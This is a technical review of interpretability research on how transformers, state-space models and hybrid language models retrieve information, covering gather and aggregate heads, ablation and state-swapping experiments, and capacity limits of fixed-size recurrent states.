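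## Retrieval heads in large pretrained models

Small models trained only on recall may not recall the way large language models do. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied pretrained models with seven to eight billion parameters and concluded that transformers and state-space models develop the same retrieval mechanism. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B (a transformer), Falcon-Mamba-7B (a pure Mamba model), Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama) and Zamba2-7B (a hybrid).

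Most of their tests use MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. State-space models do worse on it than transformers with similar scores on other tests of knowledge, unless the state-space models are trained for much longer. In those other tests, the model assigns a probability to the full text of each answer, whereas in MMLU it has to produce the letter of the right option, so it must also find that letter in the prompt.

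### Gather and aggregate heads

When Llama is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options "A. Sydney", "B. Canberra", "C. Perth" and "D. Hobart" on separate lines, followed by "Answer:", it uses two attention heads in neighbouring layers to match Canberra to the letter B.

At the line break after each option, the gather head in layer 16 attends to that option's tokens and condenses them into one vector, so the second line break comes to represent "B. Canberra". At the end of the prompt, the aggregate head in layer 17 puts most of its attention weight on the line break after the correct option and copies the summary stored there, including the option's letter.

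This resembles the induction circuit, except that a gather head can summarize a segment of any length instead of linking two adjacent tokens.

Bick and colleagues adapted the name from "Content Gatherer" heads, which an earlier study found in the transformer Chinchilla-70B. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes those heads differently, as attending from the last tokens of the prompt to the end of the correct option, so the two kinds of head may not be the same.

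The pair of heads in Llama also matters outside multiple choice. Bick and colleagues gave the full model a dictionary of 20 entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for one of the values. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

### How much depends on one head

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed Llama's 32 layers one at a time, starting from the top. The average score on six knowledge benchmarks fell steadily, but the MMLU score barely changed until they removed layer 17 (counting from 0), when it collapsed. They then kept layers 0 to 17 and removed every head in layers 16 and 17 except the gather head and the aggregate head. This pruned model still scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, the chance level, while the knowledge score stayed at 39%.

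The knowledge score is a weak control. Guessing would average about 33% on those six benchmarks, so the pruned model's score had little room to fall. Bick and colleagues also infer that MMLU requires little knowledge, because the pruned model does well on it and badly elsewhere. But an aggregate head can pick the right option only if the model has some way to tell which is right. The removed upper layers may have stored less knowledge than the scores suggest and instead helped turn knowledge into probabilities for whole sentences.

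A single head is also much less important when the rest of the model is intact. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the dictionary task and removed them from full models. Removing ten heads lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.1% to 61.9%, and removing 20 lowered it to 38.1%. The knowledge score fell only from 68.5% to 64.8% with 20 heads removed, which is better evidence that these heads specialize in retrieval. The effect also depended on the test's format. Removing 20 heads lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions from 54.9% to 47.3% in the usual format, but from 84.3% to 49.3% in a conversational one.

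Even a trailing space in the prompt changed how concentrated retrieval appeared to be. Without the space, which made the correct continuation unnatural, single heads had clear effects in dictionaries of 20 to 30 pairs. With the space, similar effects required much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suggest that the space leads the model to spread retrieval over more heads.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) independently reproduced the contrast between knowledge and retrieval by repeating the layer-removal test on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B with dictionaries of eight pairs. Retrieval stayed at chance until they kept attention layer 19, which restored 67% of the full model's advantage over chance. With 24 of the 32 layers kept, the model retained 94% of that advantage on retrieval but only 47% on knowledge. Because the critical layer was an attention layer, the experiment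 does not test whether a pure state-space model has the same mechanism.

### The same two stages in state-space models

Bick and colleagues pruned Llamba and Falcon-Mamba in the same way as Llama, treating each of the recurrence's implicit attention matrices as a head. In Falcon-Mamba, a head is therefore a single channel. The important heads were in layers 16 and 17 of Llamba's 32 layers and layers 35 and 36 of Falcon-Mamba's 64, so all three models retrieve the letter slightly past the middle of the network.

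To test what the remaining heads do, Bick and colleagues masked the heads' matrices so that Gather heads could move information only within an option, to its final token, and Aggregate heads could read only from those final tokens. They write that all three models matched the MMLU accuracy of their unmodified versions, which would mean that the two stages are sufficient.

Their own figures are less uniform across models. One aggregate head gave 98% of the minimal model's MMLU score in Llama, two gave 95% in Llamba, and four gave 86% in Falcon-Mamba. Because guessing scores 25%, the 86% amounts to only about three quarters of Falcon-Mamba's advantage over chance.

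The scores after removing one stage reveal a larger difference:

| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both stages | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Only Llama falls to near chance when either stage is missing, although Bick and colleagues describe all three models as doing so. The other two keep between 38% and 53% of their advantage over chance. If their aggregate heads depended entirely on summaries from the gather heads, removing the gather heads should have left nothing to retrieve. These two models may keep some of their advantage because a single state-space layer can do part of both jobs, as small Mambas do on associative recall. Heads in earlier layers, which remained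 intact, may also have partly condensed the options.

### How much of the agreement is independent

Llamba is poor evidence that the architectures converge, because its developers distilled it from Llama. They trained each Mamba-2 layer to reproduce first the attention matrices of the Llama layer at the same depth and then that layer's output. They also copied Llama's MLPs and embeddings and trained the whole model to match Llama's predictions. This training is why Llamba's retrieval heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Llamba still shows that Mamba-2 layers can approximate the mechanism when trained to copy a transformer.

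Falcon-Mamba provides independent evidence because it has no attention, did not learn from Llama, and was trained on different data. A shared dataset therefore can't explain why it developed similar stages at a similar depth. But the difference in data also makes it harder to attribute its lower scores to its architecture. It is a single model, and it fits the two-stage account less well than the others.

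The number of heads is also a misleading measure of how well each one works. One of Llama's attention heads outputs 128 numbers at each position, while a channel in Falcon-Mamba outputs one, and a single number can't easily select among four letters. Mamba may therefore need four channels out of 8,192 per layer because it divides its computation finely rather than because its retrieval is weak.

### What smoother mixing does to retrieval

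Bick and colleagues attribute the weaker retrieval of state-space models to smoother mixing patterns. In their plots, Llama's heads shift weight abruptly from one token to the next, while Llamba's and Falcon-Mamba's spread it over neighbouring tokens.

A gather head that does this mixes part of "A. Sydney" into the summary of "B. Canberra". In an aggregate head, smoothness makes the correct option stand out less. Suppose each summary adds support for its letter in proportion to its weight:

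| Aggregate head | A | B | C | D | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Smooth | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.2 in favour of C would change the smooth head's answer but not the sharp head's. Four smooth heads with the same weights would together give B a lead of 0.40, so extra heads can compensate.

The evidence for this account is mostly visual. Bick and colleagues did not measure sharpness across many heads or test whether sharpening a head improved retrieval. Their masking test comes closest, because it removed all the weight that had leaked onto other tokens. They report no gain in accuracy, so leakage may do little harm on MMLU. But the mask could not correct weights that were too even across the four line breaks.

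They also argue that Llamba spreads retrieval over many redundant heads, since removing 30 of them lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. But they chose those heads with the dictionary task, and their list of the 50 most important heads for that task includes none of the three that the pruned Llamba used for MMLU. They may therefore have left the relevant heads in place. The corresponding list for Llama may belong to a different model, since it omits the two heads in layer 17 that the paper singles out as strong and contains no head number above 23, although each layer has 32 heads.

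Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, offer a different explanation, based on two Mamba-2 models trained independently of Llama. They named a person, then gave the model a phone book and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to store very little. It still did poorly on long phone books, but putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

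The researchers then ran the model without the flag but copied in the step sizes from the flagged run at the ten digits of the number. This produced nearly all of the improvement, and enlarging those step sizes brought accuracy close to 100%. The recurrence can therefore isolate the relevant tokens when its step sizes are right. Without the flag, information about which entry was relevant took nearly ten layers to become clearly readable at each token and several more to affect the step sizes. By then, some of the layers that needed it had already updated their states.

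Yarden and colleagues' results suggest that a smooth pattern could result from missing information at the token rather than from a fixed property of recurrence. They did not look for gather and aggregate heads, though, and copying a phone number is a different task from choosing a letter.

### Putting attention back

Bick and colleagues also tested whether attention could repair a state-space model. They trained a Mamba-2 replacement for each Llama layer separately, using the output of the Llama layer below as input and the output of the replaced layer as the target. The assembled model's knowledge score was close to Llama's (64% compared with 69%), but its MMLU score was much lower (33% compared with 67%).

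They then restored the original Llama layers one at a time. Most restorations left MMLU unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%, recovering half of the loss. Restoring only the aggregate head from the pruning test raised it to 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer brought it to 50%. The recurrent layers below had evidently gathered enough information for an attention head to use, which supports the claim that aggregation is the harder stage for a state-space model.

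This does not show that Mamba-2 cannot aggregate. The assembled model was never trained as a whole, whereas the fully trained Llamba scores 60.7% on MMLU without attention, so training the layers together recovers more than restoring the attention layer does. Matching outputs layer by layer also favors accuracy in the largest components of the output, and the letter signal may be a small component. The test identifies what that training procedure failed to copy, which may be easier to learn in other ways.

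In Zamba2, which was trained with both attention and Mamba-2 layers, the researchers disabled nine attention heads at the last position only. The heads could still gather information at earlier positions, and the Mamba-2 layers were unchanged. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. A model trained with attention evidently comes to depend on it for aggregation. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) and *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) report a similar reliance in other hybrids, though the latter also reports some retrieval in recurrent layers.

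*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026), a follow-up by the original team, presents a method for building hybrids based on this idea. The researchers ranked the heads of Llama-3.2-1B by their effect on the dictionary task, kept the highest-ranked ones, and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. This time they trained the whole model together.

| Benchmark | No attention heads | 10 of 512 kept | Original Llama |
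|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 27.7% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.1% | 34.4% | 33.1% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 50.7% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| MMLU | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.0% |

Averaged over the five benchmarks, ten heads raised performance from 49% to 95% of the original model's. A version based on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 52% to 96%. Most of the gain came from dictionary lookup and web pages. On MMLU, the model without attention was only 6.8 points behind the original, and ten heads recovered less than half of that gap. Recurrent heads may thus be mostly able to learn to choose a letter from four options, but have much more difficulty with precise lookup in a longer list.

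Retrieval in these hybrids depended mainly on the attention heads, but the recurrent state still contributed something. In a version with 20 attention heads, 11 of them were crucial for dictionary lookup by the researchers' threshold, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Reducing the size of the recurrent state from 64 to 8 lowered the five-benchmark average from 96% to 90% of the original model's, and reducing it to 4 lowered the average to 81%.

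### Same mechanism or different ones

The conclusion that both families use the same mechanism seems to conflict with the small-model experiments of Arora and colleagues, in which attention needed two layers to recall a pair and Mamba usually did it in one. Bick and colleagues reply that those experiments used shallow models trained on synthetic tasks, and may reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to language models trained on ordinary text.

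That warning is fair, but it isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues found retrieval concentrated in a single layer of Mamba-130m, a 24-layer model trained on ordinary text, although they tested it on artificial sequences. Bick and colleagues also relied on a synthetic task, dictionary lookup, to rank the heads for their wider set of benchmarks. Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still beat chance with one stage missing, which is easier to explain if a single layer can do some of the retrieval alone.

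The tasks differ in a way that could matter more than model size. A four-token convolution can link a key to the value next to it, but it can't condense a long answer option. For that, Mamba has to use its recurrence, perhaps in an earlier layer. Arora and colleagues saw a similar change at small scale: when they removed the convolution on their tree task, Mamba switched to using two layers. They suggest that this may explain the induction-like mechanism in pretrained models. That explanation is incomplete, because Mamba with its convolution still retrieved directly on that task even though the distances varied.

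The two teams also used different tests. Arora and colleagues' restoration test shows where a model stores the association. The masking test shows that a route through the line breaks is enough to produce most correct answers, but an unmasked model may also use other routes.

Applying the restoration test to Falcon-Mamba would be more decisive. Researchers could swap the letters of two options, restore the original vectors at the line breaks between layers 35 and 36, and see whether the original letter returns. If it does, Falcon-Mamba stores its summaries where Llama does. If the letter returns only when they restore the vector at the end of the prompt, the earlier layers have already done the retrieval, as in Arora and colleagues' small Mambas.

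## What attention and recurrence each do in hybrid models

The attention and recurrent layers of a hybrid model train together, so differences between them can't come from different training data or from one model being better than another. The comparison of geometry across Jamba2's layers relied on this, and other studies use it to find out what attention and recurrence each contribute to a hybrid's answers.

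A hybrid's attention and recurrent layers are trained together, which limits what it can show about either mixer alone. Once the attention layers can look up a fact, training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn to do it too. A pure Mamba may therefore retrieve well even if a hybrid's recurrent layers retrieve nothing, as Falcon-Mamba-7B does on multiple-choice questions. Finding that a hybrid's recurrent layers do perform a task is more informative, because it shows that recurrence can do it. Even then, each type of layer receives vectors that the other has already changed.

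### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

After a hybrid model reads a text, its attention layers hold a KV cache and its recurrent layers hold a state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what each memory passes on to later tokens. They ran a model on a context, then gave it a question while keeping both memories, only the cache, or only the state. All the layers processed the question as usual. They counted the inputs stored for the short convolution as part of the recurrent state.

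Two tasks required exact retrieval, either finding a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or naming the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the other two, the context included either an instruction on how to answer, such as "Answer only in French", or a persona to adopt, such as a pirate. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both / cache only / state only | Falcon-H1-3B: both / cache only / state only |
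|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 100 / 89 / 0 | 100 / 64 / 0 |
| List position | 100 / 98 / 0 | 96 / 83 / 0 |
| Output language | 97 / 1 / 70 | 94 / 1 / 79 |
| Persona | 69 / 14 / 49 | 71 / 6 / 28 |

The models kept 64 to 98% of their full accuracy on exact retrieval with the cache alone, and none with the state alone. Language and persona showed the opposite pattern.

Seven more hybrids also retrieved nothing from the state alone, except that Falcon-H1-34B scored 2% on lists. The results for manner varied more. In Falcon-H1-7B, the persona score was slightly higher with the cache (29%) than with the state (25%), and in Falcon-H1-34B the gap was much larger (33% and 18%). But Falcon-H1-34B used the correct output language more often with the state (41%) than with the cache (25%).

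The cache contains the language instruction even when the model doesn't follow it. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in English 90% of the time, but it almost never answered in that language. With only the state, it gave the language's name in the requested language 95% of the time. Falcon-H1-34B was again an exception, naming the language in English more often from the state (65%) than from the cache (35%), though on only 20 examples.

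### Crossing the memories of two contexts

In normal use, a hybrid model never has a full recurrent state and an empty attention cache at the same time. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could have caused some of these failures. To reduce the problem, they prepared two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, and combined the cache from one with the state from the other.

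In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers took their value from the context that supplied the cache and their language from the context that supplied the state. In all nine models, the value came from the cache's context essentially every time. The language came from the state's context less reliably in the larger Falcon-H1 models, and only about 72% of the time in the largest.

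This is better evidence than the first test because neither memory is empty. However, it shows only which memory determines the answer when the two conflict, and the overridden memory could still hold a faint trace of the other answer.

The zero scores for retrieval from the state are also suspicious, because a model that retained the items in a list but not their order would still name the right one at least a tenth of the time by chance. Qwen3.5-4B got none of 600 right, so it can't have been picking at random from the list. The state may not hold the words in a form that the model can reproduce. Or, without its cache, the model may give another kind of reply, such as a request for the list, which would score zero because the scoring counted only the first word of each answer.

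A software error is a less likely explanation, though it is a real risk in such experiments. Much public code silently ignores a restored recurrent state when it processes the question as a block of several tokens. In one model, the state had no effect on the output until Afendulev and colleagues fed in the question one token at a time. They then checked every model for this fault.

### False recognition of related words

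The recurrent state does preserve some information about a list. Afendulev and colleagues borrowed a test from psychology in which people study words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", and often wrongly remember seeing "sleep". The table shows how often each model, with only its recurrent state available, answered yes when asked whether a word was in the list.

| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Falcon-H1-3B | Falcon-H1-7B |
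|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list | 98% | 93% | 72% | 99% |
| Absent but related | 87% | 89% | 45% | 99% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 1% | 0% | 18% |

The state evidently preserves the list's topic, but much less information about which words were in it. With only the cache, the first three models accepted related words at most 5% of the time. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of related words and 56% of unrelated ones, so its answers in that condition mostly reflected a bias toward yes.

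Linear attention would produce errors of this kind, although Afendulev and colleagues did not test the mechanism. Suppose that "sleep" has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.6 with each of nine related words. In linear attention, adding "sleep" to the nine related words raises the total match only from 5.4 to 6.4. Softmax attention with scores ten times as large would put about 86% of its weight on "sleep" if it were present. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also decay or overwrite their contents, so this example only roughly describes them.

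A similar test used lists that included words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked about "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these recombined words, compared with 5% or 18% when the list contained only one of the two parts. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but not how they were combined. The effect was much weaker than the effect for related words, and it disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, which accepted about half of the words whether the list contained both parts or just one.

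### Following a key through a two-hop question

Dropping a memory shows what a model can no longer do, but not how attention and recurrence work together. Kale and colleagues studied this with questions that require two lookups. Given "The ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", a model asked where the ball is must first find Alice, then use Alice to look up the garden.

They copied the residual stream vector at the last token of one prompt, the donor, into the same layer and position of another, the recipient. The donor asks about Alice's ball and places Alice in the office, in row 14 of its list of facts. The recipient asks about something else, and its facts give each possible content of the copied vector a different outcome:

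| What the copied vector contains | Answer that gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office | The donor had already found it |
| The key, Alice | Garden | The recipient places Alice there |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen | The recipient's row 14 places Bob there |
| None of these | None in particular | – |

The recipient also places Carol in the hall, which none of the accounts predicts. Subtracting the change in the score for "hall" removes any effect that raises or lowers the scores for all the places together.

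Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models: five transformers, two hybrids that run both mixers in parallel, and five that alternate them. Most of these measurements used arbitrary codes or people's names as keys and numbers as values, but the test works the same way. In Nemotron-H-8B, the key's effect grew until the input to layer 40, the last attention layer, where it multiplied the odds of the key's answer by about 3.1. Across that layer, the key's effect dropped sharply and the finished answer's effect rose sharply.

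In every model, the key had its largest effect at the input to the layer that contributed most to converting it into an answer. In the alternating hybrids, attention layers accounted for 88 to 96% of this conversion, although they are a small minority of the token-mixing layers. In Nemotron-H-8B, eight of the 32 heads in layer 40 reproduced nearly all of the transplant's effect.

The transformers followed the same sequence at broadly similar relative depths. Most of the conversion happened between 57 and 78% of the way through Nemotron-H-8B and between 52 and 77% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. It took the equivalent of about two attention layers in the alternating hybrids and about three to eight in the other models, partly because the other models have more attention layers at that depth. The key also outweighed the row pointer in some transformers but not in others, so their relative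 weight doesn't distinguish the architectures.

### What the recurrent layers contribute

To test whether recurrent layers supply the key, Kale and colleagues used two donors, one with the key Alice and one with the key Bob. They ran the Alice donor but replaced the outputs of chosen recurrent layers at the last token with those from the Bob donor, then copied the resulting vector into the recipient. The table compares the recurrent layers that had contributed most to the key with others that had contributed little. Each figure is a percentage of the effect of the corresponding unmodified transplant.

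| Model | Effect of Alice that remained: main layers / others | Effect of Bob that appeared: main layers / others |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 10 / 72 | 31 / 26 |
| Granite-H | 8 / 99 | 17 / 2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 30 / 100 | 51 / 2 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 70 / 98 | 39 / 0 |

In the first three models, the attention layer needs the output of the main recurrent layers to find Alice's location, but that output is not enough to make it reliably find Bob's. Kale and colleagues describe the process as a handoff in which recurrent layers carry the key forward and attention converts it into the answer.

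"Carry" is a loose description, because the residual stream would carry the key forward even without the recurrent layers. Those layers must be adding to it, but the experiment doesn't show where the added information comes from. In all five alternating hybrids, a linear probe for the key improved most across an attention layer. Attention may therefore also perform the first lookup, from the ball to Alice, and the recurrent layers may strengthen the result or change its form.

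Zeng and colleagues similarly conclude that in hybrids, softmax attention retrieves information, while linear attention helps determine what it retrieves. They found the same computation in hybrids built with Gated DeltaNet and with Mamba-2, and in the larger models it was spread over several blocks.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Some hybrids have recurrent layers after their last attention layer. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers could look up a fact by themselves. At the last token of a test prompt, they replaced only the states of these layers with states from another prompt. They used two versions of the replacement, which differed only in where Alice and Bob were.

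| | Test prompt | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
| Bob | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
| Carol | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question about | Alice's ball | Carol's cup | Carol's cup |

If the final layers look up Alice in their own state, the second replacement should make "kitchen" more likely. If they copy the other prompt's answer, it should make "hall" more likely. The second replacement multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 in Nemotron-H-8B, 1.7 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, 1.5 in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and 1.3 in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. When Kale and colleagues rearranged the rows in two of these models, the effect followed the person rather than the row.

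This rarely changed the answer, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. In Nemotron-H-8B, accuracy was only about 3 percentage points lower with the second replacement than with the first. When the researchers left out that attention layer's contribution at the last token, the swap changed the top answer from "garden" to "kitchen" in a further 22% of cases. These final layers matter little in normal runs, since replacing their outputs with average values lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.3%.

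Three other hybrids showed no such effect. RecurrentGemma-9B's state is a vector without the key-value structure of Mamba-2's matrix, but the other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, use Mamba-2. Architecture alone can't explain the difference, because Nvidia made the 9B-v2 model, which shows the effect, by pruning and distilling the 12B-v2 model. The effect also nearly vanished when the values were room numbers instead of places, even when each number was a single token, and Kale and colleagues don't know why.

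Even where the effect exists, attention may have helped create the stored pair. Earlier attention layers may already have added information about Alice to the vector for "garden" before these final layers process it. The result shows that recurrence can look up a stored pair, but not that it formed the pair without attention.

### Why one study found retrieval and the other did not

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state is not an addressable memory. Kale and colleagues found hybrids in which later layers can query that state by key, though the two groups' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions.

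Afendulev and colleagues required the exact answer, whereas Kale and colleagues measured changes in odds. If an answer has a probability of 1%, multiplying its odds by 2.7 raises the probability to only 2.7%, so the model would still fail a test that requires the exact answer.

The models also differ in where their attention layers are. Kale and colleagues found retrieval only in recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. Neither Qwen3.5 nor Falcon-H1 has such layers, because Qwen3.5 ends with an attention layer and Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer. The dictionary values, which were short arbitrary strings, also differed from those Kale and colleagues used, and they found that the effect depends strongly on the type of value.

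Finally, dropping the cache removes the context from every attention layer, including those that would normally help the recurrent layers form a good query. Kale and colleagues avoided this by swapping in a state from the same model's run on a similar prompt. They found that the model's final vectors were no more unusual after the swap than in normal runs, though they acknowledge this doesn't guarantee that every inserted state was natural. Their test is therefore better at detecting weak retrieval, while Afendulev and colleagues' test is better at showing that weak retrieval is not enough to produce an answer. Dropping the cache in Nemotron-H-8B, with place names as values and odds as the measure, would test this explanation directly.

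### Removing one kind of layer

Michalak and Abreu removed attention from RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 by setting its output to zero. The models had to find one sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. Accuracy fell to 0% in all three, even though attention worked normally until they began generating the answer. Repeating the text and question in the prompt, a method meant to help recurrent models, did not restore accuracy.

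This intervention has the same weakness as dropping a cache, and Michalak and Abreu note that it distorts the input to every later layer. A milder test on RecurrentGemma-2B supports their conclusion better. When they hid only the target sentence from attention during generation, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. When they removed attention only while the model read the text, accuracy rose to 68.8%. In this model, the other layers can evidently prepare usable keys and values without attention, but the model needs attention to read them.

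Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends only on attention. This agrees with Kale and colleagues' result for RecurrentGemma-9B, but not with their results for four hybrids that use Mamba-2. Attention matters much more for some tasks than for others. Removing it from Jamba-Mini-1.6 lowered the model's score by about 42 points on MMLU, but by only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of basic language tests such as judging sentiment. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads limited the loss on MMLU to six points. The 42-point drop resembles the effect of disabling a few attention heads in Zamba2.

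In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each kind of mixer in turn from two small hybrid models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Without attention | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

Recurrence seems much more important than attention for ordinary prediction, but the Qwen comparison is unfair because it removes either 18 recurrent layers or 6 attention layers, along with their MLPs. The Falcon comparison is more reliable because it removes one mixer from every layer and leaves the rest intact. The increase there was still about 53-fold without recurrence and 3.2-fold without attention.

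The benchmark scores don't show this contrast clearly. Both models fell to about 25% on MMLU whichever mixer was removed. That is the score expected from guessing, so the test couldn't show which removal did more damage. Removing the same number of randomly chosen layers or components also gave similar average scores.

Borobia and colleagues also report that removing six random layers from the Qwen model raised perplexity, on average, 66 times as much as removing its six attention layers. However, that average comes almost entirely from one of five trials, which happened to remove the first layer. In the other four, perplexity averaged about 350, lower than the 625 without the attention layers. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that attention layers are more dispensable than others.

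### Training a hybrid to use its recurrent state

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3.5. Removing attention harmed retrieval more, while removing recurrence harmed ordinary text prediction more. They then tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions about texts averaging 84,000 tokens, letting information from the text reach the question through both attention and recurrence or through only one of them.

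Accuracy was 30.2% with both attention and recurrence, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with recurrence alone. Attention alone preserved 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text and 46% when it didn't. It preserved 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. The recurrent state therefore seems to contribute more when a model has to infer an answer or combine facts, although the differences are moderate.

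Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on question answering. In one version, they added a second training objective in which attention couldn't see the text, so the model had to answer from its recurrent state.

| Training | Both memories | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| With the recurrent objective | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |

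The near-total failure with recurrence alone was partly a result of training, since accuracy in that condition more than quadrupled without any increase in the size of the state. Some of the gain may come from training the model to answer without a cache, a condition whose unfamiliarity complicates the other studies. When Lee and colleagues used the opposite objective, which blocked the recurrent state instead, accuracy with recurrence alone still rose to 11.3%, though the model had never been trained in that condition.

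However, training without a cache can't directly explain the gain when both memories are available, since the model isn't missing either one. Most of this gain came from datasets with long texts. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, accuracy rose from 24.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 33.7% with the recurrent objective. On DROP, which has short passages, it fell slightly, from 48.6% to 46.9%.

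## Fixed-size state or training: what causes the remaining gaps

The largest remaining gap between the two families is in exact recall, where transformers look up details in a long text much more reliably than purely recurrent models do. A recurrent model's fixed-size state might be too small, or it might be large enough but the model fails to learn how to use it. If the state is too small, the gap should grow with the amount the model has to recall, shrink as the state gets larger, and persist however much the model is trained. If training is the cause, the gap should shrink with better optimizer settings, more data, or weights transferred from a model that already has the skill. A third possibility is that the layer's update rule can't carry out the computation a task requires, however large the state is.

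The cause of the remaining gaps affects how similar the two families' representations could become. Different training could lead a model to keep information it now discards, but information that doesn't fit in the fixed-size state cannot appear in any later vector.

### The counting argument

A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Suppose a model reads a random string of L tokens, each from an alphabet of D, and then has to repeat it. Everything it writes depends only on its state at the end of the string, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. There are Dᴸ possible strings, and therefore

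share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold, whatever its update rule or parameter count. A random string of 300 letters contains 300 × 4.7 = 1,410 bits, so a model whose state holds noticeably fewer bits must copy most such strings incorrectly.

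A transformer needs memory too, but its cache grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that takes the last n tokens it has written, finds them in the original string, and outputs the token that followed them there. This is an induction circuit that matches n tokens instead of one. It can fail only if the same n tokens occur twice in the string. For 300 random letters and n = 5, the probability of such a repeat is below 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%.

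Copying is an extreme case because the model has to keep everything. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that recalling a single value needs a similar amount of memory when the question comes last. If one person runs a recurrent model on the text and passes the state to a second person, who alone knows the question, the second person can continue from the state and get the answer. Because the first person didn't know the question, the state must contain the answers to all possible questions. For associative recall in a text of n tokens, the state therefore needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to n.

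Letting a recurrent model write out intermediate steps before it answers doesn't help, because it computes those steps from the same fixed-size state. A transformer of constant size can do the task. Wen and colleagues also prove that adding a single attention layer to a recurrent model closes the gap, provided the model can write out its steps.

These theorems describe what happens as texts get longer. They are consistent with a recurrent model recalling perfectly from a text that is short relative to its state, so one has to work out the limit in each case.

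### Failures far below the limit

In the recall task that Arora, Rathi and colleagues gave to small models, each text had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. If half of these are keys and half are values, specifying either one takes 12 bits, and the whole list contains at most

32 × (12 + 12) = 768 bits

A lack of raw capacity can't be the reason the two-layer Mamba gave the correct answer an average probability of only 90%, with scores that varied between training runs. At Mamba's default settings, one layer of width 256 has 512 channels with 16 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total. At 16 bits per number, that is about 170 times the capacity the layer needs.

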